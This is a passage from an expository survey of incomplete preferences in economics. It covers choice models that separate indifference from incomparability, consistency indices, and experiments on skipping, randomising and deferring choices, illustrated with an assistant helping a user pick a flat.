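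Anyone with transitive preferences who accepts exactly the undominated options satisfies Eliaz and Ok's axiom on every finite menu. Suppose she rejects y because the menu contains something she prefers. If we keep moving from that option to a better one until none is left, we reach an undominated option z, which she prefers to y because her preferences are transitive. She accepts z and never accepts y when z is available, so the axiom doesn't require her to accept y. Conversely, if her choices from all possible menus satisfy the axiom, there is a transitive strict preference under which she accepts exactly the undominated options. That preference ranks x above y if she never accepts y when x is available.

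### The improvement test

Comparing her two answers gives a behavioural test based on the small-improvement argument. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would accept only A+ from the larger menu. Instead, she still accepts B but no longer accepts A.

Gerasimou (2021) explains in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* that Eliaz and Ok's criterion generalises this. If someone is indifferent between two options, she accepts both or neither whenever both are available. If she accepts one and rejects the other from one menu, but accepts the rejected option from a different menu that contains both, she finds them incomparable. The flat-hunter does this with B and A, so the criterion classifies the case as incomparability, not indifference.

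The test can establish incomparability but not indifference. She always accepts both flat A and its twin one floor up or rejects both, which fits indifference. Gerasimou points out that such choices fit incomparability equally well, because replacing every indifference with incomparability leaves the undominated options unchanged. Rejecting B when an improved A appears wouldn't prove that she was indifferent between A and B either. A large enough improvement, such as raising A's home-life score to 7, would make her prefer the improved flat to B even though she couldn't rank the original A against B.

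Eliaz and Ok avoid the problem by assuming regularity, which requires that for every unranked pair that is not a tie, there is a third option the user ranks against one member of the pair but not the other. A+ does this for A and B, but none of the six flats does it for B and M. She prefers both to C and can't rank either against A+, A or A−, so she accepts B and M whenever they are available, just as she would if she were indifferent. Adding an improved version of B, B+ at (4.4, 7.4), shows that B and M are not tied, because she prefers B+ to B but can't rank it against M. An assistant that shows only the original flats can't learn this difference from her choices.

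A user with a complete ranking can also pass the improvement test if she accepts any option close enough to the best one available. Suppose she ranks flat A+ first, B second and A third. She accepts both A and B when they are the only two available, but rejects A when A+ is added. Luce studied preferences with such a threshold in 1956. Bouacida found that a looser model, in which people have a complete ranking but the menu affects how far down it they will accept options, could account for 96% of observed choices in an experiment with paid tasks.

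Improving each flat in turn rules out these explanations. When the flat-hunter chooses from A, B and A+, an improved version of A, she rejects A but accepts B. A fixed ranking can explain this only if it puts B above A. When she chooses from A, B and B+, an improved version of B, she rejects B but accepts A, which requires A to rank above B. No fixed ranking can do both, no matter how far below her top-ranked flat she is willing to go.

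Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer improved both options in a 2006 experiment, described by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, on choices between gambles. In a version for flats, the assistant offers the user A+ today, B+ today, or a choice between A and B next week, where A+ and B+ are improved versions of A and B. A user who prefers A, or considers A and B equally good, does better to take A+ now. If she would rather wait than take either improved flat, she is giving up a sure gain to avoid deciding, which suggests that she finds A and B incomparable. But she may also expect to learn something during the week, in which case her incompleteness is tentative.

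### Two models of what an undecided person does

So far the user has accepted every undominated flat. This is the *undominated-choice* model:

c(S) = all x in S such that she prefers no y in S to x.

When someone must pick just one flat, a model of incomplete preferences allows her to pick any flat she finds acceptable. No record of such forced choices can refute the model, because someone who found all the flats incomparable could have made any of those choices. The model becomes testable if we record every flat she finds acceptable, because someone who found them all incomparable would have to accept them all.

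People often do something else when they're undecided. Gerasimou quotes a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, couldn't choose between them and left with neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. Gerasimou's *dominant-choice* model, published in 2018, describes this behaviour:

c(S) = all x in S such that x ≽ y for every y in S.

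If no option meets this condition, c(S) is empty and the person defers. Here are the models' predictions for five menus, alongside the choices of a user who ranks flats by the sum of their two scores.

| Menu | Complete ranking by total score | Undominated choice | Dominant choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, C} | A | A | A |
| {A, twin of A} | both | both | both |
| {A, B} | both | both | defers |
| {A, B, A+} | A+ | A+ and B | defers |
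| {A+, A, A−, C} | A+ | A+ | A+ |

Under dominant choice, the assistant can tell indifference from incomparability without an improved flat. The user is willing to take either flat when offered A and its twin, but takes neither when offered A and B. By Gerasimou's criterion, two options are incomparable when she never chooses either of them while the other is available. Unlike Eliaz and Ok's criterion, this one doesn't rely on regularity. The model also doesn't predict that she will defer just because a menu is long, since she takes A+ from the menu of four flats.

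The model is also easy to refute. Gerasimou proves that someone's choices fit it exactly when they meet four conditions:

- She accepts any option that is the only one available.
- Her choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference.
- If she accepts x from a menu, she accepts it from every smaller menu that contains x.
- If she accepts x from a menu containing y, and accepts y from another menu, she accepts x from the two menus combined.

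The condition about single options matters because a user who turns down both A and B may dislike both. The assistant should therefore check that she would take each flat on its own before it infers anything from a deferral. Even then, deferral has other causes. In Gerasimou's example with four options, w, x, y and z, someone picks w over x and y over z but defers at every other menu of two or more. Incomplete preferences explain these choices, but so does a complete ranking combined with a limit on how complex a menu the person can handle.

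Whether the user's choices look consistent also depends on how the assistant records a deferral. If it records "later" as another option, she appears to choose A over "later" when A is the only flat, but "later" over A when B is added, which violates the weak axiom. If it records that she chose nothing, her choices among flats remain consistent. Gerasimou prefers this second approach because the first makes it harder to see how much of the user's behaviour is rational.

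If the user ticks both A and B, the dominant choice model implies that she is indifferent between them, but under the undominated choice model she may instead find them incomparable. An assistant therefore can't work out her preferences from her answers without some assumption about how she behaves when undecided.

### When rational preferences produce a cycle

Incomplete preferences can make her look irrational if she has to pick exactly one flat each time. Suppose she picks A from {A, B}, B from {B, A+} and A+ from {A, A+}. No complete ranking fits these picks, because A would have to be above B, B above A+, and A+ above A. The picks satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which only rules out direct reversals between two options, but they violate the strong axiom, which also rules out longer cycles.

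Each pick is still undominated, and her underlying preferences are transitive. Her picks form a cycle because she had to choose even from the pairs she couldn't rank. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, concludes more generally that rational people with incomplete preferences can make intransitive choices. Luce and Raiffa remarked in 1957, in a passage that Costa-Gomes and colleagues quote, that such cycles often occur when people force themselves to choose between incomparable options. A reward model trained on the flat-hunter's three picks would treat at least one of them as noise.

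Mandler later turned the same idea into a test, which Gerasimou describes. Suppose she owns A+ and is willing to swap it for B, and then B for A, though she strictly prefers neither flat in either swap. She ends up with A, which she ranks below A+. If she had been indifferent in both swaps, transitivity would make A+ and A equally good, so at least one swap involved an incomparable pair. If a series of swaps ends with an option she ranks neither above nor below the first, the test is inconclusive.

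### Scoring imperfect records

Real users make slips, so an assistant needs a measure of how far a record is from fitting a model. The *Houtman–Maks index*, from 1985, counts the smallest number of choices one would have to drop or change to make the rest fit. For complete rankings,

HM is the smallest number of menus S, across all rankings ≽, at which c(S) differs from the best options in S according to ≽.

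Costa-Gomes and colleagues give a small example, which translates into four forced choices among flats:

| Menu | Pick |
|---|---|
| {A, B} | B |
| {A, A+} | A+ |
| {B, A+} | A+ |
| {A, B, A+} | A |

Her picks from the pairs rank A+ first, B second and A third, so her pick of A from all three doesn't fit. No ranking fits all four picks, since A would have to be both above and below B. Changing the pick of A to A+ would make them consistent, so the index is 1. It would also be 1 if she had picked B from the three flats, even though that is a less serious mistake. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester's "Swaps" index, from 2015, instead counts the better options she passed over, so it is 2 for A and would be 1 for B.

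The same calculation works for the other models. Suppose the user answers the five menus in the earlier table as dominant choice predicts. Her record scores 0 against that model, but 2 against any complete ranking, because her two deferrals would have to become choices. It also scores 2 against undominated choice, which never predicts a deferral.

When people tick sets of options, Gerasimou counts partial mistakes as less than whole ones. The penalty at each menu is

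1 − (number of options in both the ticked and predicted sets) ÷ (number in at least one of them).

If a model predicts that a user will tick A+ and B and she ticks only A+, the penalty is ½. If she ticks A+ and A, the penalty is ⅔, since the predicted and ticked sets share one of the three flats they include. If she ticks only A, the penalty is 1.

A low score means little if almost any record would get one. The usual check is to simulate random choices from the same menus and score them the same way. The four menus above allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible records of forced choices, and six of them fit a ranking perfectly, so a random chooser would get a perfect score a quarter of the time. Costa-Gomes and colleagues calculate that with all 26 menus of two or more options from a set of five, a random chooser would get a perfect score less than once in two billion tries.

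Deferral makes the test easier to pass, because it leaves fewer choices that could contradict each other. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues had each simulated person defer at the same menus as a real participant and choose at random from the remaining menus. About one in ten of these simulated people made no inconsistent choices. An assistant that introduced a "later" button would need the same correction before praising its users for becoming more consistent.

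Models that allow incomplete preferences also have more ways to fit a person's choices. Six options have 4,683 complete rankings, ties included, but 209,527 reflexive and transitive relations once incomparability is allowed. Gerasimou therefore simulated 100,000 random choosers facing 50 menus with the option to defer. Their best (lowest) scores were 27 for a complete ranking, 26 for undominated choice and 18 for dominant choice. Gerasimou counted a real person's choices as a reasonable fit if they scored 10 or less.

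If a person's choices fit a model of incomplete preferences better than random choices do, this shows that they follow some pattern, but not that incompleteness explains it. In Gerasimou's experiment, a complete ranking and undominated choice explained the choices of 92 of the 273 people analysed equally well, and Gerasimou classified these 92 as having complete rankings. That is a reasonable convention, but an assistant that adopted it would miss some users with incomplete preferences.

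### What the choices can't settle

Choices that seem to show incomplete preferences might instead come from a complete ranking applied with errors, or from a complete ranking that changes from one occasion to the next. Some choice records are consistent with all three explanations, and others can be used to tell them apart only with extra assumptions.

| Record | Incomplete preferences | Complete ranking with errors | Changing ranking |
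|---|---|---|---|
| One forced pick of A over B | fits | fits | fits |
| One pick each of A over B, B over A+ and A+ over A | fits | fits with one error | fits with one change |
| Many picks: even split for A and B and for A+ and B, always A+ over A | fits | fits if she errs more with unlike flats | fits |
| Sets of acceptable flats that pass the improvement test both ways, every time | fits | fits only if the same errors recur | fits if she ticks whatever she might want on some day |
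| Always defers at {A, B} and {A+, B}, never at {A, A+} | fits | fits if she puts off hard comparisons | fits if she waits to see how she will feel |

The record of repeated picks is the most instructive because it closely resembles incomparability. The Bradley–Terry model can't explain it, because even splits would require B to have the same score as both A and A+, and she would then pick A over A+ half the time. A complete ranking can explain it if the error rate differs for each pair. Two versions of one flat are easy to compare, but a short commute and a large kitchen are not, so she may have a definite preference between A and B and still misjudge it almost half the time.

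A changing ranking explains the record without assuming that she makes any errors. Suppose she gives working life a weight of 0.7 on half the days and 0.3 on the other half. With the higher weight, A+ scores 6.9, A 6.5 and B 4.9. With the lower weight, B scores 6.1, A+ 4.9 and A 4.5. She picks B over both versions of A on exactly half the days, and never picks A over A+. Each day's pick is correct for that day, so the assistant has a different problem. It would need to find out which weight is likely to prevail while she lives in the flat.

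Changing rankings can even produce cycles. If she has three equally common moods, in which she ranks the flats A–B–M, B–M–A and M–A–B, she will pick A over B, B over M and M over A two-thirds of the time each, although her ranking is transitive in every mood. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, re-examines experiments designed to provoke intransitive choices, starting with Amos Tversky's from 1969, and reports that many of the data sets fit a mixture of transitive rankings. But if she made all three of those picks every time, no mixture would fit, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of them.

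*Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) extends Eliaz and Ok's method to repeated choices, to separate indifference from indecision when someone's choices vary at random. This helps once the assistant has reason to believe that the user has no strict preference, but a user whose strict preference changes with her mood can make the same choices.

Offering her flat M is one way to tell a change of mood from incomparability. If her ranking changes only because the weights on working life and home life change, she will never pick M from {A, B, M}, because no weighting ranks M first. Someone who finds the three flats incomparable may well pick it. Comparing the flats two at a time would not separate the two cases, because M beats each of the others at some weights. The test works only if she trades off the two scores at a constant rate on any given day. If she cares most about balance on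 some days, M can come first, and picking it no longer rules out a changing ranking.

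## How much incompleteness experiments have found

Economists have been testing people for incomplete preferences since the 1980s, and their estimates of how many people have them run from about 10% to 98%. Much of that spread comes from differences in method. Experimenters have to decide what happens when someone says they are undecided, and that affects how many people say so. If there is no penalty, some people will say it to save effort. If a coin flip then makes the choice, people who like leaving the choice to chance will say it too.

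### Letting people skip a comparison

Nielsen and Rigotti found an unusual way to reward honest answers. Participants compared gambles that paid one amount if the Merriam-Webster dictionary's "word of the day" three days later was a verb, and another amount if it wasn't. They could rank either gamble higher, call the two equal, or say they didn't know. An algorithm then estimated each participant's preferences from the pairs she had ranked or called equal, ignoring those where she said she didn't know. The experimenters paid her according to what the algorithm inferred she would choose in a question she never faced, rather than giving her a gamble she had picked in this part. Guessing could therefore make the estimate less accurate, and answering "I don't know" every time would leave the algorithm with no data. A flat-finding assistant could similarly promise to book a viewing at a flat the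 user hasn't rated, based only on the pairs she was willing to rank.

The main sample was 639 Americans recruited online. Each compared 25 gambles with one that paid $9 for a non-verb and $11 for a verb, and 25 with one that paid $14 for a non-verb and $2 for a verb. Of these people, 252 (39%) skipped at least once. Across the whole sample, people skipped 2.1% of comparisons with the first gamble and 3.3% with the second. Those who skipped at all skipped 3.3 of their 50 comparisons on average, and the most anyone skipped was 17. The flat-hunter can't rank seven of her fifteen pairs, a larger share than anyone in this sample skipped.

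Stray clicks alone probably don't explain the 39%. If everyone hit the wrong button in 1% of questions, about 40% of people would skip at least once in 50 questions, but those people would average only 1.3 skips. The actual average was 3.3. When a gamble was paired with itself, 93% of people called the two equal and fewer than 1% skipped, so most understood the buttons.

Nielsen and Rigotti told participants little about the algorithm used in the payment scheme, so someone with odd beliefs about it might gain by misreporting. However, they tried two very different algorithms and got much the same answers. About a quarter of participants clicked for more detail, and they were about seven percentage points more likely to skip than the others. Some of the others may not have understood what skipping was for, or people who read instructions carefully may also examine their preferences carefully.

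The skips roughly matched what theory predicts. If someone can't rank a gamble against the $9/$11 one, she shouldn't prefer the $9/$11 gamble to anything that pays more than the unranked gamble in both cases. Across both reference gambles, 87% of the strict preferences covered by this prediction matched it, as did 78% of those covered by the corresponding prediction for gambles that pay less. However, the same predictions held about as often for "exactly the same" answers (89% and 79%), so this check can't show that people used the two buttons differently. Better evidence that they did is that people tended to call gambles equal when the payoffs were similar and to skip when the payoffs were far apart.

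### Harder questions and forced answers

Nielsen and Rigotti gave 200 new people five comparisons with some amounts hidden, and the share who skipped at least once rose to 76%. Participants knew only that each hidden amount was between $0 and $20. When the gambles were "$14 or x" and "$14 or y", 36% skipped. About half skipped when the payoffs were long strings of arithmetic containing x and y.

Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign that incompleteness grows with complexity. But even someone who did all the arithmetic wouldn't know what x and y were, so the 76% reflects both complexity and missing information. An assistant should simplify the description when the problem is complexity and look up the missing fact when the problem is missing information.

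People in the main sample also faced the same 50 comparisons with only two possible answers. In 14% of the cases where they had stated a strict preference in the free version, they picked the other gamble in the forced version. About 95% of participants did this at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that such reversals reveal incompleteness people aren't aware of. If both reversals and skips count as incompleteness, 98% of participants have incomplete preferences.

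That figure is weak evidence. A typical participant stated about 45 strict preferences, and if she reversed each with a probability of 6.5%, she would have a 95% chance of reversing at least one. People make errors this often even when the right answer is obvious. In 11% of the comparisons where one gamble paid more in both cases, people failed to rank it higher, though presumably very few of them were unsure whether they preferred more money.

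The pattern across questions is better evidence. The comparisons that people skipped most often were also the ones that other people reversed most often, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. Skips and reversals probably share a cause, but the cause could be that the comparisons are difficult, rather than a gap in people's rankings.

Forced answers also produced more cycles. Violations of transitivity made up 4.0% of the forced choices that could be tested, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences in the free version. Mandler's account of rational cycles predicts that unranked pairs will cause some of these violations. In the forced version, 29% of violations involved a pair that the person had skipped or called equal in the free version, compared with 22% of the consistent cases. The other 71% of violations involved only pairs the person had been willing to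 rank. Adding a "can't say" button should therefore give an assistant somewhat cleaner data and lose few answers, but plenty of noise should remain.

### Unsettled tastes or unsettled beliefs?

Nielsen and Rigotti tested whether the skips came from unsettled beliefs about the chance of a verb or from unsettled tastes for risk. They asked people to estimate that chance and say whether they were sure. 47% were unsure. Of these, 43% had skipped at least once, but so had 36% of those who were sure. People with wider ranges of beliefs skipped no more often than others.

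They then gave about 300 new people the same gambles with known odds, by showing them cards marked "verb" or "not a verb" and promising to draw one on a live stream. Of these people, 37% still skipped at least once, whereas known odds should have removed most of the skipping if unsettled beliefs were the main cause. Among people who put the chance near a half, the skip rate was 3.0% of comparisons without known odds and 2.0% with them. Among those who put it near a third, the rates were 2.9% and 3.1%.

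Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that imprecise tastes matter more than imprecise beliefs. They reach this conclusion by elimination, so "tastes" includes anything that remains once the odds are known, such as trouble weighing up four payoffs. Still, better information about the odds would have helped few of these people decide.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) found strong signs of unsettled beliefs. Their participants, mostly business and economics students at Maastricht University, were given a list of 21 choices between two urns of red and black balls. Either urn paid €15 if the ball drawn was the student's chosen colour. Urn A's contents were known and went from 100 red balls in the first row to 100 black balls in the last, in steps of five. Urn B's contents were unknown. In each row, a student could take A, take B, or tick "I am indifferent",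 in which case a fair random device chose the urn.

Both urns offer the same prize, so attitudes to risk drop out, and anyone who wants the money wants the better chance of winning. If a student treats urn B as equivalent to, say, a 40% chance, she should take A above 40% and B below it, and be indifferent in one row at most. But 48% of the 35 students analysed chose the random device in two or more rows, and most of them did so in neighbouring rows. This is what one would expect of someone who thinks the chance with B lies anywhere between 33% and 47% and can't rank the urns while A's chance is in that range. (Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 of the original 55 students for choices such as turning down a certain win, and report similar results with them included.)

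In a control experiment, a sure €7.50 replaced urn B, so attitudes to risk still mattered but beliefs no longer did. Only 10% of the 40 students used the random device more than once. In a further experiment with 38 students, urn B's prize rose to €20. About 60% used the device repeatedly, and they did so at higher chances of winning with A, as the theory predicts, though the shift was statistically clear in only two rows.

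The main urn experiment doesn't contradict Nielsen and Rigotti, because its design rules out unsettled tastes. The control is harder to reconcile with their results, because students could have shown unsettled tastes there and mostly didn't. But the control used a stricter count. A student had to use the device twice in 21 rows to be counted as having unsettled tastes, whereas one skip in 50 was enough for Nielsen and Rigotti. The rows also came in order, which helps people find a single switching point, while Nielsen and Rigotti shuffled theirs. The control had only 40 students, so Nielsen and Rigotti's larger samples deserve more weight for gambles like theirs. Both experiments provide little evidence about a user weighing her commute against her friends.

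### Measuring the width of the gap

Lists like the urn list can also show how large an undecided region is. Suppose a person chooses between an even chance of $20 or nothing and a sure amount that rises by a dollar in each row. She takes the gamble up to $7, takes the sure amount from $10, and is unsure in between. If her utility functions have the form u(x) = xᵃ, the gamble is worth a sure 20 × 2^(−1/a) dollars to her, which is $7 when a is about 0.66 and $10 when a is 1. The unsure rows correspond to a multi-utility representation with exponents from about 0.66 to 1. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered an experiment to estimate utility as a range in this way, using lists on which people may defer some rows.

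The share of people who report such a range depends heavily on what reporting it commits them to. Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer let participants mark rows where they were "not sure", but still made everyone name a single switching point, so being unsure didn't get them out of a decision. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 87% of participants marked some rows. In the 1980s, Michèle Cohen, Jean-Yves Jaffray and Tanios Said offered an "I do not know" answer that let the experimenter choose for the participant, and only about 10% of people displayed indecision.

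Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, let people randomise in any row of a list. Most participants randomised in most questions, over ranges that Agranov and Ortoleva call "very large". Nielsen and Rigotti say that between 50% and 75% of participants randomised in a way that fits imprecise preferences.

A person who wants to avoid deciding may also give up a small gain for more time, as in the earlier example of taking A+ or B+ today or waiting a week. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, ran that test with lotteries, and enough participants postponed that the researchers called preferences "significantly incomplete". Participants were still risk-averse overall when the experiment allowed for incompleteness. Cettolin and Riedl object that this reading assumes a link between having incomplete preferences and wanting flexibility. Someone who expects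 her mood to change may want to keep her options open even if she has a complete ranking every day.

### Choosing among gift cards

Lotteries make incomplete preferences harder to identify, because people may hesitate over the arithmetic instead. Gerasimou avoided this by using six pairs of £10 gift cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop and restaurants in a Scottish university town. The figures here come from the December 2024 version of the paper, which analyses 273 of 282 participants. Its cut-off for a good fit is 5 out of 50 decisions, stricter than the cut-off of 10 described earlier, so the shares in the two versions aren't comparable.

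Each participant saw 50 menus of two to four pairs of cards and could tick as many pairs as she liked. About half the participants also had an "I'm not choosing now" button. At the end, one randomly selected menu came back, and the participant normally made a final choice from it. She kept a £2.40 bonus if she had ticked that choice, £1.20 if she hadn't, and £2.10 if she had put off choosing. Putting off a choice therefore cost 30p, and changing her mind cost £1.20. If she had ticked everything on the menu, she got one of the options at random and kept the full bonus.

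Gerasimou then asked which model came closest to each person's choices: a complete ranking, undominated choice or dominant choice.

| Best-fitting model | No button (138 people) | "Not choosing now" button (135 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking | 44% | 22% |
| Incomplete preferences | 12% | 33% |
| No good fit | 44% | 45% |

Across both groups, incomplete preferences best fit the choices of 22% of people. The difference between the groups is more useful for designing an assistant. The share classed as having incomplete preferences was nearly three times as large in the group with the button to defer, and the share classed as having complete rankings was half as large. Both groups took part in the same university laboratory, though on different dates. The experiment's design accounts for part of the higher share of incomplete preferences, because dominant choice predicts deferrals,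 which people without the button couldn't make.

These labels aren't very stable. Gerasimou split each person's menus into an early and a late half. Of the 74 people who had the button and whose choices were fitted well, only 15 had the same best model in both halves and overall. Seventeen moved from incomplete preferences to a complete ranking, while eight went the other way. Some people may have worked out what they liked during the experiment, so an assistant should occasionally return to a pair that a user couldn't rank at first.

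### Hedging, noise and complexity

A person can have a complete ranking and still like to randomise, which could account for much of the urn experiment's results. Suppose a student thinks urn B is equally likely to contain only winning balls or none. She dislikes not knowing which, so she values each option by averaging the square roots of her chances of winning in the two cases. Every option gets a single number, so her preferences are complete.

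- Urn B scores (√1 + √0) ÷ 2 = 0.50.
- Urn A with a known 30% chance scores √0.3 ≈ 0.55.
- A coin toss between the urns gives her a 65% chance if B is full of winning balls and a 15% chance if it has none, so it scores (√0.65 + √0.15) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.60.

She strictly prefers the coin toss, because it limits how much depends on the unknown urn. By the same calculation, she prefers the coin in all six rows where A's chance is between 15% and 40%. With a €20 prize in urn B, and utility proportional to money, the range becomes 20% to 55%. When a sure €7.50 replaces urn B, she never strictly prefers the coin, because nothing is unknown. Her complete preferences therefore reproduce the general pattern of all three experiments, provided she judges the coin and the urns as a single gamble. Cettolin and Riedl show that someone who values an unknown urn by a weighted average of its best and worst cases would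 choose the coin at most once, but under that rule the coin has no hedging value when one urn's odds are known.

*Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), the published version of their paper, also covers preferences for randomisation. Nielsen and Rigotti summarise it as concluding that incomplete preferences explain some of the randomising and a preference for randomising explains the rest. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) address the problem more directly. They count a choice as evidence of incompleteness only if it falls outside what broad classes of complete preferences allow. Many choices that violated standard expected utility theory were also inconsistent with these broader classes. The three researchers attribute deliberate randomising to indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences, so hedging is only part of the explanation. It also can't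 easily explain the skips in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, since skipping a comparison didn't give anyone a mixture of the two gambles.

Cognitive noise is harder to rule out. People may misapply a complete ranking, especially when two options are close in value. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky decision again, and that researchers often read this as evidence against stable, complete preferences. Noise explains these changes just as well, and it also explains the reversals and many of the cycles in Nielsen and Rigotti's data. It can explain skips too, if people know when they are likely to err.

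Gambles with very different payoffs can have similar values, so the finding that people skip such gambles doesn't rule out this account. If the chance of a verb is one in three, the $9/$11 gamble is worth $9.67 on average and the $14/$2 gamble is worth $10. Improving each option in turn could help separate noise from incomplete preferences, but none of these experiments repeats that test enough times to measure how many people pass it.

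Complexity explains why the arithmetic strings produced so many skips, and it may explain some of those in the main experiment too. It explains less about the gift cards, which involved no probabilities. Even there, 51% of the people with the button used it at least once. They put off 12% of choices between two pairs of cards but only 4% of choices among four, whereas people overwhelmed by long menus would put off more of the choices among four. Dominant choice can produce this pattern if most people have a favourite, because a longer menu is more likely to include it. In the headset experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, which also involved no gambles, 35% of people paid to defer.

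The estimates below run from lowest to highest. They count different things, so differences between rows don't show that one group was more undecided than another. In *Comparative incompleteness*, Karni and Viero (2023) propose common measures of how incomplete a person's preferences, beliefs and tastes are, which would make future results easier to compare.

| Experiment | What counts as incompleteness | People | Estimate |
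|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rigotti, main sample | Skipping a comparison | 639 | 3% of comparisons |
| Cohen, Jaffray and Said | Displaying indecision when the experimenter would choose | not given | about 10% of people |
| Cettolin and Riedl, sure amount | Using the random device at least twice in 21 rows | 40 | 10% of people |
| Gerasimou, no button | Best fit to a model of incomplete preferences | 138 | 12% of people |
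| Gerasimou, with button | Best fit to a model of incomplete preferences | 135 | 33% of people |
| Nielsen and Rigotti, known odds | Skipping at least once in 50 | about 300 | 37% of people |
| Nielsen and Rigotti, main sample | Skipping at least once in 50 | 639 | 39% of people |
| Cettolin and Riedl, unknown urn | Using the random device at least twice in 21 rows | 35 | 48% of people |
| Gerasimou, with button | Putting off at least one choice in 50 | 135 | 51% of people |
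| Agranov and Ortoleva | Randomising in a way that fits imprecise preferences | not given | 50–75% of people |
| Nielsen and Rigotti, hidden amounts | Skipping at least once in five | 200 | 76% of people |
| Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer | Marking any row "not sure" | not given | 87% of people |
| Nielsen and Rigotti, forced choice | Reversing at least one stated preference | 639 | 95% of people |
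| Nielsen and Rigotti, combined | Skipping or reversing at least once | 639 | 98% of people |

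## When people put off choosing, and why

In the gift-card and headset experiments, between a third and a half of the people who could put off a choice did so at least once, even though waiting could cost them money. Incomplete preferences would explain this, but so would people not much wanting any of the headsets. Psychologists approached the problem by studying what happens when someone who would happily buy one product is also offered a second.

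### Adding a second option

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice Under Conflict*, argued that people put off choosing more often when they have reasons to prefer different options. In one of their problems, people imagined seeing CD players on sale. According to UXmatters' *The Nature of Choice Sets and Their Affect on Decision Making* (2011), when only a cheap, popular Sony was on sale, 66% would buy it and 34% would wait. When a more expensive and more sophisticated Aiwa was also on sale, 27% would buy the Sony, 27% the Aiwa, and 46% would wait. Fewer people waited when the second player was instead plainly worse than the Sony.

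Someone with a fixed, complete ranking of the Sony, the Aiwa and waiting might switch from waiting to the Aiwa when it is added, but would never switch from the Sony to waiting. The 12-point rise in waiting therefore needs another explanation, and Tversky and Shafir proposed that people find trade-offs unpleasant to make.

Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir found a similar pattern among doctors in 1995. The doctors considered a patient with osteoarthritis whom they were about to refer to a surgeon. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) report in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* that 47% of the doctors would also start him on a new drug when only one was available, but 28% would when there were two to choose from.

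Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, tried to find out what it is about the second option that makes people wait. In the first study, 190 students imagined buying speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and a shaver. They saw either one attractive model, or the same model next to a second one that was equally attractive or clearly inferior. These are the average answers across the four products:

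| Models on offer | Would buy | Need more information | Would look at other brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attractive model | 59% | 13% | 28% |
| Two equally attractive models | 48% | 9% | 43% |
| One attractive and one inferior model | 73% | 8% | 18% |

The second attractive model led students to look at other brands rather than seek more facts about the two in front of them. A user torn between flats A and B may likewise ask for more listings, although these won't help her rank A and B.

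People waited about as often when the models differed on four features as when they differed on two. In a second set of problems, even small differences between the models raised the share of people who waited by 11 points. Dhar concluded that people wait when options are close in overall appeal, regardless of how many trade-offs the choice involves.

The students may have inferred from seeing two good offers that good offers are common, which would make it sensible to keep looking. To test this, Dhar showed 300 new students the same five products before giving them one or two to choose from. On average, 36% put off the choice when given one attractive product, 47% when given two, and 18% when given an attractive and an inferior one.

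In a third study, 30 students thought aloud. Those who put off choosing between two attractive products averaged about as many favourable thoughts about one (2.6) as about the other (2.4). Those who chose averaged 2.6 about the product they took and 1.4 about the one they turned down.

In the fourth study, students who first rated how every feature affected their choice were 17 percentage points more likely to defer, apparently because the exercise made the two products seem more equally appealing. An assistant that walks a user through every detail of A and B may therefore make her decision harder. Practice at trading features against money made people less likely to defer, so the assistant may help more by asking how much extra rent she would pay for a shorter commute.

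### Replications that point the other way

The central finding has not held up well. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) re-examined published data, ran 40 replications with 26,703 people in total, and concluded that the results cast doubt on the earlier research. In *New Insights into the Dynamics of Deferred Decisions*, an abstract from when the project had 35 replications, Evangelidis (2020) reported that people who saw two options with a trade-off were mostly *less* likely to defer than people who saw only one of them.

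Doctors no longer show the effect either. Altinger and colleagues randomly assigned 402 American primary care doctors to see either one alternative to a patient's current plan or at least two. The doctors chose an alternative in 44% of decisions when they saw one and in 62% when they saw more. In the scenario updated from Redelmeier and Shafir's study, the share rose from 57.5% to 68%, whereas in the original study it fell by 19 points.

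A doctor who picked at random would also choose an alternative more often as the list grew, two-thirds of the time with two alternatives and four-fifths with four. But in a second scenario, about back pain, the share of doctors choosing an alternative stayed between 55% and 59% whether they saw two, three or four, so random picking can't fully explain the results. A better objection is that Altinger and colleagues deliberately chose drugs with similar risks and benefits, so doctors may have been indifferent between them and had no reason to wait. Staying with an existing plan also differs from choosing nothing.

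The replications are also consistent with conflict making some people wait, because a second option gives people who dislike the first one something to choose. Suppose 60% of flat-hunters would take flat A if it were the only one available, 60% would take B, and liking one has nothing to do with liking the other. With only A available, 40% wait. With both available, 16% like neither and 36% like both. Even if half of those who like both wait because they can't decide, only 34% wait in total. Waiting would rise above 40% only if more than two-thirds of the people who like both flats waited.

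An assistant therefore has no good reason to expect that a second attractive flat will make its users put off choosing more on average. One of its users might still take either flat if she saw it alone, but neither if she saw both. To identify such a user, the assistant has to know how she responds to each flat alone and to both together.

### What happens when people may wait

In laboratory experiments at the University of St Andrews, Costa-Gomes and colleagues showed each participant all 26 menus of two to five headsets that can be made from a set of five. The headsets cost about the same but had different strengths. Of the 282 people in the analysis, 128 had to choose every time, while 154 could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

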